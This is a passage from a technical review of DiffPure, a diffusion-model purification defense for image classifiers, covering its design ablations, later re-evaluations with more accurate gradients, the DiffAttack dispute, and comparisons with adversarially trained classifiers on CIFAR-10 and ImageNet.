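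The gap suggests that an attacker benefits from including the classifier in the objective, which makes sense because a purified image of a frog can differ greatly from the original in mean squared error and still look like a frog. The gap doesn't show whether the gradients were accurate, because both attacks had to differentiate through the same purifier, and a fault in that computation would have weakened both.

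All these checks compare attack success rates, which reveal bad gradients only when an attack fails badly enough. Comparing the gradients themselves would be more direct. If the purifier takes only a few steps, ordinary backpropagation fits in memory, and the adjoint method should give nearly the same gradient for the same image and noise. Nie and colleagues report such a comparison only for their one-dimensional Gaussian example.

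## Experiments on the design choices

Nie and colleagues also ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed. They varied the timestep t*, the sampler and the classifier, and measured the results with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients. Other groups later repeated most of these tests with stronger attacks. They confirmed the trade-off in choosing t*, but found that random denoising had a much smaller advantage and that adding an adversarially trained classifier no longer helped.

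### How much noise to add

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Their text gives the best t* as 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for StAdv. The first two values are probably swapped, because the main benchmarks use 0.1 against ℓ∞ and 0.075 against ℓ2. In the next sentence, they also infer from the best timesteps that the ℓ2 attack changes images the least, which only makes sense if ℓ2 has the smallest t*. The attack budgets fit this order too, since a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

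With stronger attacks, the best timestep was higher. Lee and Kim tried 30 to 300 noising steps against PGD with EOT, and robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks peaked at about step 200. At that point the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 at DiffPure's usual step 100. Li and colleagues, the developers of *ADBM*, tested a narrower range with a deterministic DDIM sampler that took five denoising steps:

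| Noising steps | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | 42.2 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

Robust accuracy was still rising at step 150, which is consistent with a peak near 200. Over this range, robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points and clean accuracy fell by 4.5. Kang and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of noise worked best, and that their attack worked against some earlier DDPM purifiers that used small amounts.

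The strength of the attack probably explains why the peak moved. Adding noise prevents some of the errors an attacker can cause, but it also makes the classifier get more images wrong even without an attack. A stronger attack leaves more errors to prevent, so more noise can be added before it starts causing more errors than it prevents. A defender who chose t* using the original tests would therefore have chosen too little noise for the later attacks.

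### Random and deterministic denoising

In their largest ablation effect, Nie and colleagues replaced the reverse SDE with two other ways of using the same diffusion model. One was the probability-flow ODE, which adds no fresh noise during denoising. The other was Langevin sampling, the method behind most energy-based purifiers. It skips the noising half and starts directly from the input xₐ, following

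dx = ½ λ [ s(x, 0) − (x − xₐ)/σ² ] dt + η √λ dw

The term with xₐ pulls the image back toward the input. The constant λ sets the speed, σ² sets how weak the pull is, and η sets the amount of noise. Of the 96 combinations Nie and colleagues tried, λ = 0.1, σ² = 100 and η = 1 worked best, and these values make the pull almost zero.

| Sampler | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) |
|---|---|---|
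| Reverse SDE | 89.02 ± 0.21 | 70.64 ± 0.39 |
| Probability-flow ODE | 90.79 ± 0.12 | 39.86 ± 0.98 |
| Langevin sampling | 87.36 ± 0.09 | 38.54 ± 1.55 |

The paper suggests that the ODE did badly because it has much less randomness, and that Langevin sampling did badly because it uses only the score function for clean images, which may be unreliable on perturbed ones. The Langevin result also shows that adding fresh noise isn't enough to do well. At its best settings, Langevin sampling adds noise with a total variance of 0.1, nearly the same as the 0.11 that the reverse SDE adds from t* = 0.1, yet it did no better than the ODE.

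Later comparisons found a much smaller difference between random and deterministic denoising. One of them is in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which also studied the role of randomness more directly. All the later tests in this table used PGD with EOT and compared the random sampler DDPM with the deterministic sampler DDIM.

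| Comparison on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Random (%) | Deterministic (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6 | 39.9 | 30.8 |
| Lee and Kim, step 100 | 44.8 | 37.2 | 7.6 |
| Li and colleagues, step 100 | 45.8 | 41.2 | 4.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, step 100 | 41.0 | 36.2 | 4.8 |
| Lee and Kim, step 200 | 50.4 | 51.3 | −0.9 |

The deterministic sampler scored about the same under the old and new attacks, while the random sampler lost about 25 points. Much of the original gap may therefore be due to the original attack being less effective against random denoising. But the comparison is imperfect because AutoAttack and PGD are different attacks, DDIM is closely related but not identical to the probability-flow ODE, and the later groups used different numbers of denoising steps and, in one case, a smaller diffusion network.

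Another result from Lee and Kim complicates the explanation. They attacked the probability-flow ODE with PGD and found 70.5% robust accuracy with adjoint gradients but 36.0% with exact ones, so the adjoint method can fail badly even when the denoising is deterministic. But their ODE took only ten steps of 0.01, and the adjoint method becomes less accurate as steps get larger. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001 for their SDEs and may have done the same for the ODE. Their robust accuracy of 39.9% for the ODE is close to Lee and Kim's 36.0%, which suggests that their attack on the ODE worked fairly well and that their attack on the SDE did not. The SDE's random noise could have weakened that attack by making the gradients vary from run to run, or by making the path harder to reconstruct.

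Lee and Kim also tried attacking one sampler with gradients from the other. At step 100, gradients from DDIM reduced the accuracy of the DDPM defense to 46.7%, almost as low as the 44.8% that DDPM's own gradients produced. An attacker can therefore compute gradients through a deterministic version of the denoising half and still reduce accuracy almost as much.

Nie and colleagues tried to make DiffPure more robust by adding more randomness, drawing t* for each purification from a range around 0.1. Robust accuracy rose from 70.64% to 72.14 ± 1.45% with a range of 0.085 to 0.115, but fell to 69.21 ± 2.74% with a range of 0.075 to 0.125. Standard accuracy fell slightly in both cases. The 1.5-point gain is about as large as the spread between runs, so it could be chance. It was also measured against AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, so it is weak evidence in any case.

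Liu and colleagues added randomness differently, using a corrector, an extra sampling step that Song and colleagues designed for image generation. In preliminary tests, this improved robustness but slightly lowered standard accuracy. They reason that more randomness makes the attacker's gradients vary more, so the attacker needs more EOT runs to get an accurate average. Such a gain may shrink when the attacker uses more runs.

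### Denoising steps and repeated rounds

Fewer denoising steps would make DiffPure faster. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both kept the noise at step 100 and removed it in fewer steps. The table gives standard and then robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, in percent. Li and colleagues used the stronger attack, with 200 PGD iterations and 20 EOT runs, compared with 20 and 10 for Liu and colleagues.

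| Denoising steps | DDPM, Li and colleagues | DDPM, Liu and colleagues | DDIM, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5 / 45.8 | 85.9 / 47.3 | 93.5 / 41.2 |
| 10 | 84.8 / 41.0 | 73.3 / 36.7 | 92.2 / 41.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 / 31.3 | 49.5 / 21.8 | 92.4 / 42.2 |
| 1 | 17.6 / not tested | not tested | 91.8 / 41.4 |

DDPM needs many steps, while DDIM works about as well with one as with 100. Both groups link the difference to randomness, and Liu and colleagues add that DDPM produces worse images when it skips steps. The worse images seem to matter more. When DDPM uses five steps instead of 100, the classifier mislabels far more clean images, and these errors account for more than three quarters of the loss in robust accuracy. The attack's success rate on images that were classified correctly without it rises much less.

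A one-step DDIM purifier is therefore an attractive alternative to the original design. It runs the diffusion network once instead of 100 times. Its standard accuracy is slightly higher than that of 100-step DDPM, and its robust accuracy is about four points lower. Li and colleagues also tested it against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, and ℓ2 attacks. Its robust accuracy averaged 49.3% over the three kinds of attack, compared with 49.1% for five steps. Using fewer steps also makes the defense easier to test. Li and colleagues' attack on the 100-step version runs the network 400,000 times per image, while attacking a five-step version would take only 20,000 runs.

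Lee and Kim varied the number of steps separately for the defense and for the surrogate process that supplies the attacker's gradients. More steps in the defense made it more robust, especially with DDPM. Attacks on the full DiffPure were weaker when the surrogate had fewer steps, with robust accuracy of 46.8% at 20 steps, 50.1% at ten, and 62.9% at four. For the ten-step ODE, a four-step surrogate was almost as effective as the exact gradient, leaving 36.4% robust accuracy compared with 36.0%. DiffPure's path is random, which makes it harder to approximate in a few steps than the ODE's deterministic path.

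A defender can also purify an image several times in a row, as GDMP does. Lee and Kim found that on CIFAR-10, with 100 noising steps per round, each additional round raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy. On ImageNet, with 200 noising steps per round, a second round raised robust accuracy from 19.8% to 25.0% and lowered standard accuracy from 64.8% to 59.1%. These changes resemble the effect of a larger t*, perhaps partly because repeating a round adds more noise in total. Two rounds at t* = 0.1 add noise with a combined standard deviation of 0.46, the same as one round at t* = 0.15.

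Lee and Kim's attack worked best with the same number of rounds as the defense when the defense used one or two. Against three rounds it worked best with two, and against five with three. A test that always used the defense's number of rounds would have overstated the robustness of the longer defenses.

*LoRID* (2024) compares one long round of purification with several short ones that have the same total number of steps, and proves that the short rounds can greatly reduce the error that purification itself introduces. This is plausible because the early steps of the noise schedule add the least noise. One round of 100 steps adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, while two rounds of 50 add a combined 0.24. The comparison therefore doesn't hold the amount of noise fixed, and a smaller error on the image doesn't guarantee that less of an attack survives.

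### The classifier and the diffusion model

Nie and colleagues also combined DiffPure with adversarial training by giving purified images to an adversarially trained WideResNet. The combination had higher robust accuracy than either defense alone under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. They recommended using DiffPure to improve existing adversarially trained classifiers.

Lee and Kim found the opposite under ℓ∞ attacks, using PGD with EOT, gradients from direct backpropagation and five denoising steps. TRADES, in the first row, is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The second classifier was also trained on generated images.

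| Adversarially trained classifier | Alone (%) | With purification, step 100 (%) | With purification, step 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.3 | 54.0 ± 1.0 | 51.5 ± 2.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 69.0 | 58.2 ± 0.5 | 53.0 ± 1.4 |

Purification lowered the better classifier's accuracy by 11 points at step 100 and 16 at step 200. The combination still did better than purification with an ordinary classifier, which was about 45% accurate at step 100, but the better classifier did best without the purifier. The different gradients can explain why the two groups disagree. Nie and colleagues used exact gradients to attack the classifier alone but adjoint gradients to attack the combination, so adding the purifier also weakened the attack.

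Liu and Wei found that purification moves an image much farther from the original than the attack does. This larger change may harm an adversarially trained classifier, which is trained for small perturbations and may not be prepared for the different details that a diffusion model fills in. Lee and Kim did not test whether further training on purified images would solve this problem.

The choice among ordinary classifiers has little effect on robust accuracy if the sampler is random. Liu and colleagues put the same DDPM purifier in front of five networks, from the older VGG-16 to a vision transformer, and robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was between 66.9% and 70.3% for all of them. The choice of diffusion model matters more. With the same classifier and timestep, robust accuracy under their strongest ℓ∞ attack was 41.0% with a small DDPM network and 48.9% with the larger network that DiffPure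 uses. This eight-point difference is larger than most of the later differences between samplers.

### Does the robustness come from randomness or denoising?

The sampler tests don't show why purification works. It might shrink the attacker's perturbation or only keep the attacker from knowing which perturbation to use. Liu and colleagues separated these effects with what they call a deterministic white-box attack, in which the attacker is given the random numbers the defense will use. This attack would be realistic if someone learned the seed of the defense's random number generator, but its main use is to measure what the purifier can do without secrecy.

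DDPM kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise or only the noise in the denoising steps, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. DDIM, whose only randomness is the initial noise, lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. Liu and Wei report that accuracy fell to 16.8% when nothing was hidden from the attacker. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and are poor at removing perturbations. If the noising step were enough to remove the attack, as Nie and colleagues had proposed, knowing the noise should have helped the attacker much less.

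Liu and Wei independently ran the same kind of test. On CIFAR-10, a DDPM purifier kept 71.9% robust accuracy under PGD, 59.3% when the attack also used EOT, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers. On ImageNet, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so even the 29.5% may be too high.

They attribute most of the previously reported robustness to randomness, based on the drop from 71.9% to 23.7%. That comparison exaggerates the role of randomness, because PGD without EOT is a weak attack on a random defense. Li and colleagues' stronger attack reduced robustness to 45.8% without using the random numbers. The 23.7% that remains when the attacker knows those numbers is about half of that figure, although the two groups did not test identical systems.

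Liu and Wei found that the choice of random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as a perturbation of the size an attacker may use. The best attack therefore differs from run to run. Attacks computed for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08, and an EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for a particular run. The lower this correlation, the more robust the defense appeared.

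Liu and Wei describe this part of the robustness as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. The term is too dismissive for the usual threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know the random numbers. Even with perfect gradients, such an attacker couldn't choose the best perturbation for the coming run. The best they can do is maximize the average chance of an error, which is the purpose of EOT. Secret randomness does protect an image against a single attempt, but it gives less protection against an attacker who can try the same image repeatedly.

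To explain the robustness that remains without secrecy, Liu and Wei measured how much purification shrinks a small perturbation η when the random numbers r stay the same:

compression rate = ‖ g(x + η, r) − g(x, r) ‖ / ‖η‖

Here g is the purifier. A rate of 0.25 means that two slightly different images are a quarter as far apart after purification, though both may have moved far from the originals. The table gives the compression rate and then the robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the random numbers. "Reverse only" is DDPM without the noising half.

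| Timestep | DDPM | Reverse only | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 / 0.1% | 0.46 / 0.6% | 0.64 / 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 / 8.6% | 0.25 / 18.5% | 0.36 / 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.23 / 23.7% | 0.20 / 34.9% | 0.28 / 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.20 / 35.3% | 0.18 / 43.0% | 0.24 / 15.6% |

The purifiers that compress more are also more robust, and the results for all three samplers lie close to a single curve. The most surprising result is in the middle column, where leaving out the initial noise made the purifier more robust in this test. The noising step therefore contributes secrecy but little or no compression, nearly all of which comes from the denoising network.

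The table also helps explain the effect of the timestep. Kang and colleagues suggested that purifiers with few steps are vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute. That may be part of the reason, but the compression rate also improves with the timestep, and measuring it requires no gradients. A larger t* therefore seems to reduce the perturbation, not just weaken the attack.

DDPM has an advantage over DDIM here even though the attacker knows all of its random numbers. The reverse SDE gives the score twice as much weight as the probability-flow ODE does, and following the score draws nearby images together. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with a data variance of 0.01, denoising from t* = 0.1 shrinks a small difference to 8% of its size with the SDE, but only to 30% with the ODE. Some of the random sampler's remaining lead in the later tests may therefore come from better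 denoising.

In Liu and Wei's theory, the compression occurs in directions in which real images vary little, such as fine random speckle, while differences in directions in which they vary a lot pass through almost unchanged. An attacker can therefore do better with a perturbation that looks more like ordinary variation between photographs.

Liu and Wei also used the compression rate to estimate robustness without attacking the purifier. If purification shrinks a perturbation to 23% of its size, an attack with a budget of 8/255 should be about as effective as an attack on the classifier alone with a budget of 1.8/255. They measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier on each purified image and used the results to predict robust accuracy at timestep 100. They predicted 10.6% for DDIM and measured 10.9%. The predicted and measured accuracies were 26.0% and 23.7% for DDPM, and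 40.9% and 34.9% for the reverse-only version. The last two predictions may be too high because the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, and an attacker can look for a direction that shrinks less.

The predictions for ImageNet are 42.2% for DDPM and 38.0% for the reverse SDE, but only 0.5% for a fast deterministic sampler with 20 steps. These predictions have not yet been checked with attacks.

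## Re-evaluations with more accurate gradients

Several groups later repeated the main CIFAR-10 test of DiffPure but computed the gradient in other ways. They kept the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and, like Nie and colleagues, purified each attacked image once before classifying it. They measured robust accuracies between 45.3% and 53.5%, compared with about 71% in the original tests. This puts DiffPure well behind the adversarially trained classifiers it had beaten in those tests.

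### Results on CIFAR-10

Lee and Kim took their gradients from a surrogate process with 20 denoising steps, the most that fit into 40 GB of memory. Li et al. and Kassis et al. used checkpointing, which gives exact gradients. Li et al. also cite a result from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen et al., 2023), which used checkpointing too. There is some dispute about which gradients Kang et al. used in their attack, DiffAttack.

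| Group | Attack | Gradient method | Classifier | Images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 EOT runs | Adjoint | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | 74.38 ± 1.03 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 EOT runs | Surrogate | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | 46.84 ± 1.44 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 EOT runs | Surrogate | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | 51.13 ± 0.87 |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, 100 steps, 20 EOT runs | Disputed | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | 46.88 |
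| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, 100 steps, 20 EOT runs | Disputed | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | 45.31 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradient attack | Checkpointing | Probably WideResNet-70-16 | Probably 256 | 53.52 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 EOT runs | Checkpointing | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | 45.83 ± 1.27 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 EOT runs | Checkpointing | WideResNet-28-10 | 256 | 48.05 |

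The details of Chen and colleagues' result come from other papers. Li and colleagues list it next to other results for the larger classifier, and Kassis and colleagues cite the work as a precedent for testing 256 images.

Liu and Wei describe 46.84% and 45.83% as comparable estimates, but the first is for the smaller classifier and the second for the larger one. On the larger classifier, Lee and Kim measured 51.13%, five points more than Li and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the surrogate process, which doesn't give the full gradient. They also think Chen and colleagues used too few attack steps or EOT runs.

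Li and colleagues checked whether their own attack used enough EOT runs and steps. Robust accuracy was 45.64% when they doubled the EOT runs to 40, and 46.16% when they doubled the attack steps to 400. Neither differs from the original 45.83% by more than the spread between runs, so increasing either further would probably not strengthen this particular attack.

Kassis and colleagues also report 35.16% for the larger classifier, using one purification at a time. That figure doesn't belong in the table because the attacker had many chances instead of one. Their test purified the image again at each of up to 100 attack steps and counted any wrong label as a success.

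Better gradients account for only part of the drop from the original result. The next table combines the original result for WideResNet-28-10 with three results from Lee and Kim, who tried both attacks with surrogate gradients.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| PGD with EOT | 74.4 | 46.8 |

With AutoAttack, using more accurate gradients lowers robust accuracy by seven points. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD without changing the gradients doesn't lower it at all, but making both changes lowers it by 24 points. PGD is therefore much the better attack, but only with the more accurate gradients. The top-left figure comes from a different group, so the comparison isn't exact, but the pattern is too strong for that to matter much.

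### Why PGD beat AutoAttack

AutoAttack is normally a stronger test than PGD. Lee and Kim also ran both attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, and under the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy was 2.6 to 3.9 points lower with AutoAttack. PGD was the stronger attack against DiffPure and ADP, the older score-based purifier, both of which add random noise to the image. ADP's accuracy was 59.5% under AutoAttack and 33.5% under PGD.

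Li and colleagues found the same reversal using exact gradients for both attacks. Their version of DiffPure with five deterministic denoising steps kept 62.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, both with 20 EOT runs. They suggest that the randomness interferes with AutoAttack's step-size adjustment. AutoAttack shortens its steps when the loss stops improving, but against DiffPure the loss also fluctuates randomly, so the attack may shorten its steps at the wrong time. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, which these fluctuations don't affect.

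AutoAttack also tends to stop too early. Croce and colleagues had warned that it stops working on an image once the classifier mislabels it, which is reasonable if the classifier always gives the same label. But if DiffPure mislabels an attacked image in 10% of purifications, it will almost certainly do so at least once over 100 attack steps, and the attack will record a success. When the tester purifies the finished image again, the label is still right 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues make the same point about single misclassifications, so DiffAttack keeps optimizing images that the classifier has already misclassified.

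Lee and Kim gave PGD 200 steps and AutoAttack only 100, but this probably explains little of the gap, since Li and colleagues gained nothing by going from 200 steps to 400. Randomness is a better explanation, because AutoAttack fell further behind PGD in Lee and Kim's tests as the noise increased.

AutoAttack can still work if the tester averages over enough runs. Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% with ten AutoAttack steps by averaging each gradient over 128 runs, which reduces the random error to about 40% of what it is with 20 runs.

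Kassis and colleagues compare their result with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues had measured using AutoAttack and checkpointing, and say the 14-point difference confirms faults in the earlier gradient code. It may, but Li and colleagues got a 20-point gap just by switching from AutoAttack to PGD with the same gradients. Three separate studies, each with a different implementation, got AutoAttack results of 62 to 64%, which suggests a problem with the attack itself when it averages over few runs.

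Two other standard attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy less than PGD did. Li and colleagues used exact gradients and an ℓ2 budget of 1 to run the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that causes an error. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 74.8% under Carlini–Wagner and 78.3% under DeepFool. PGD reduced it to 60.8% in 200 steps.

Lee and Kim therefore advise testing any diffusion-based purifier using PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, and full or surrogate gradients instead of adjoint ones. They also advise against relying on BPDA, which left DiffPure with 81% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's weakness to diffusion purifiers noticeably changing even clean images, which makes the identity function a poor approximation of them.

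Recent work largely follows this advice. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a new purifier using 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT runs and exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) uses the same number of steps and runs on CIFAR-10 but approximates gradients where it can't compute them in full. The main obstacle is computing time. Lee and Kim estimated that one experiment with 30 denoising steps in the gradient computation would take almost ten days on an A100 GPU.

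### The dispute over DiffAttack

DiffAttack adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

L = L_class + λ · L_dev, where L_dev is the average over t of w(t) · d( x(t), x′(t) )

Here x(t) is the image at time t while DiffPure is adding noise, x′(t) is the image at the same noise level during denoising, and d is a distance. The weights w(t) are equal in the published tests. Maximizing L_dev pushes the denoising path away from the noising path. Kang and colleagues added this term to provide a signal at intermediate steps in case the gradient of the classification loss vanishes or explodes. Applying it at times spread over the whole process worked better than applying it only near the beginning or end.

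They also support the extra loss with a theorem. It bounds the distance between the distributions of x(t) and x′(t) for attacked images by a sum of three terms, one of which grows with the score network's error. Kang and colleagues infer that a large deviation between the paths indicates a large error in the score, which should help the attacker. But another term in the bound depends only on the size of the perturbation and the amount of noise:

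√( 2 − 2 exp( −‖δ‖² / (8(1 − α)) ) )

For a perturbation δ that uses the full budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this term is about 1.4 at t = 0.1 and no smaller at earlier times. The theorem bounds the total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore holds for any score network, and the case for the extra loss depends on experiments.

In those experiments, DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy on the smaller classifier from 70.64% to 46.88%. Kassis and colleagues object that DiffAttack's extra loss isn't necessary. In their tests, ordinary AutoAttack with exact gradients lowered accuracy to 48.05%, and they attribute the gap of about one point to the different test images. They also found no clear advantage from the extra loss in tests that purified each image several times and used the same gradients for both attacks.

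This shows that an attacker with exact gradients doesn't need the extra loss. But it doesn't show that exact gradients caused DiffAttack's original success. If DiffAttack used the adjoint method against DiffPure, as Kassis and colleagues themselves say, its success must have had another cause.

Kang and colleagues tested three weights for the extra loss. Robust accuracy was 54.69% with λ = 0.1, 46.88% with λ = 1 and 53.12% with λ = 10. Changing the weight changed the result by up to eight points, so the loss evidently had some effect. They did not report a test with λ = 0, which would have shown how well the attack worked without the extra loss. The result for λ = 0.1 can't replace that test, because the two losses are on different scales and even a tenth of the second one may be substantial. DiffAttack also continues after the first wrong label, which may explain part of its success.

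The extra loss most likely compensates for inaccurate gradients, so it would not be needed if the gradients were exact. Errors in the adjoint gradient can build up over the whole denoising path, but the gradient from an intermediate step passes through only part of that path.

Kang and colleagues attacked a DDPM purifier with 100 denoising steps, and robust accuracy on the smaller classifier fell from 75.00% under BPDA to 54.69%. Both sides agree that the new attack's gradients came from checkpointing. But the attack also changed the loss, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients either.

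### How much the agreement means

On WideResNet-28-10, three groups measured robust accuracies of 46.84%, 46.88% and 48.05%. They wrote separate attack code and used different methods, so a mistake in one program is very unlikely to have caused the drop from 70%. Wrong gradients also can't produce a false success, because an attack succeeds only if it finds an actual image within the budget that DiffPure mislabels. The original figure was therefore too high.

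The three results are so close partly by luck. A robust accuracy near 47% has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 512 test images and 3.1 points with 256, so one would expect even equally strong attacks to give results more than 1.2 points apart. The results for the larger classifier have a more typical spread, from 45.3% to 53.5%.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that their exact gradients were slightly better than the surrogate, based on a figure of 48.28% for Lee and Kim's result. That figure seems to be a misprint that adds the standard deviation of 1.44 to Lee and Kim's average of 46.84%. The same happened with GDMP, where 24.06% plus 0.47 became 24.53%. With the correct average, the surrogate attack on DiffPure is about one percentage point stronger than the exact-gradient attack, although it also used 20 times as many steps.

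The attacks agree on a robust accuracy of about 47%, but each result is an upper bound, and DiffPure's true robust accuracy could be lower. All the attacks search for a perturbation by following averaged gradients from the original image, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Kassis and colleagues stopped after ten steps, and more steps would probably lower their result.

The agreement also disappears under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

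| Classifier | Nie and colleagues (%) | Lee and Kim (%) | Kang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58 | 79.45 | 64.06 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60 | 82.97 | 70.31 |

In the ℓ2 test, Lee and Kim's attack was no stronger than the original, but DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by another 10 to 15 points. If Lee and Kim's had been the only re-evaluation, the original result would have seemed to hold up.

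Lee and Kim's step size may be the reason. They list a single PGD step size of 0.007, while DiffAttack begins with steps of 1.0, twice the budget. If they also used 0.007 for the ℓ2 attack, 200 steps could move the image by at most 1.4, and only if all the steps pointed the same way. Steps that follow noisy gradients partly cancel, so the attack may never have used its full budget.

At a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 71.88% on the smaller classifier and 75.00% on the larger one, compared with 82.81% and 81.25% for attacks using adjoint gradients.

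### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet has had fewer re-evaluations, and they disagree. The table gives robust accuracy for the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Classifier | Nie and colleagues (%) | Lee and Kim (%) | Kang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 38.71 | 28.13 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39 | not tested | 31.25 |
| DeiT-S | 43.18 | not tested | 32.81 |

Kang and colleagues' table of these results gives the diffusion length as 0.015, a tenth of the t* = 0.15 in the original tests. This is almost certainly a misprint. If it were correct, the defense would be much weaker and the comparison unfair. In a separate experiment on ResNet-50, they report exactly the same accuracies, 67.79% on clean images and 28.13% under attack, for a length of 150 steps out of 1,000 (0.15). At 50 steps, robust accuracy had already fallen to 12.46%.

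Lee and Kim's figure of 38.71% is probably too high, because they ran only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Memory also limited their other ImageNet experiments to ten denoising steps, and a surrogate that short would be a crude approximation of DiffPure's 150. When the defense itself used few enough steps for the attack to match them, robust accuracy was 19.8%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the shorter purifier was also less accurate on clean images, but the attack on it did use the right gradients.

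An attacker doesn't need to know which classifier DiffPure is protecting. Kang and colleagues created adversarial images using DiffPure with ResNet-50, then tested them on DiffPure with the other two classifiers. Accuracy was 37.28% with WideResNet-50-2 and 39.62% with DeiT-S, only six to seven points higher than when they attacked those systems directly. The caption labels this a CIFAR-10 test, but the classifiers and the ResNet-50 result match those of the ImageNet test.

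### Where this leaves adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers of the same size. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 66.0% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 46.8%. With WideResNet-70-16, the figures were 70.0% and 51.1%. The test was easier for the adversarially trained classifiers, because Lee and Kim used only 20 PGD steps against them and 200 against DiffPure. AutoAttack, a harder test for these classifiers, lowered the two best results to 63.4% and 66.6%, which are still more than 15 points above DiffPure's results under PGD.

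On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Lee and Kim's evaluation had a robust accuracy of 39.1%, about the same as they measured for DiffPure but 11 points higher than DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack.

Adversarial training has also improved since DiffPure appeared. The strongest adversarially trained model in Li and colleagues' comparison, a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, has 93.3% accuracy on clean images and 70.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The latter is about the robust accuracy Nie and colleagues first reported for DiffPure. The model's training set included about 50 million images generated by diffusion models. These later results suggest that, at least for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model is more useful as a source of training data than as a purifier, whereas the original DiffPure tests had suggested the opposite.

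DiffPure keeps a clear advantage over adversarially trained classifiers against attacks that those classifiers were not trained on. Li and colleagues compared the five-step version of DiffPure with classifiers trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a selection of 100 ImageNet categories. The table shows the adversarially trained classifier with the best ℓ∞ result on each dataset.

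| Dataset and defense | Clean images (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 93.3 | 70.7 | 29.0 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 95.6 | 64.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| SVHN, DiffPure | 93.9 | 39.7 | 63.3 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial training | 79.5 | 50.3 | 23.8 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-100, DiffPure | 77.3 | 22.2 | 58.4 | 55.5 |

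On all three datasets, adversarial training beats DiffPure by 24 to 29 points on the attack used in training and trails it by more than 30 points on the others. The comparison favors DiffPure in one respect, because a defender worried about several kinds of attack could train against all of them. DiffPure's ℓ2 results may also be too high. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 200 steps of size 0.005 with a budget of 1, so the attack could use the whole budget only if every step pointed in the same direction.

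DiffPure also does well against attackers who can't compute gradients. Li and colleagues ran three attacks on CIFAR-10 that use only the system's outputs. The five-step DiffPure kept between 90.3% and 90.9% accuracy, while the 2023 classifier kept between 76.3% and 82.1%. DiffPure's random outputs make these attacks harder, so part of its lead may again come from the attacks being weakened. Against adversarial images made for an unprotected classifier, both defenses kept about 90%.

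## Tests that purify the same image many times

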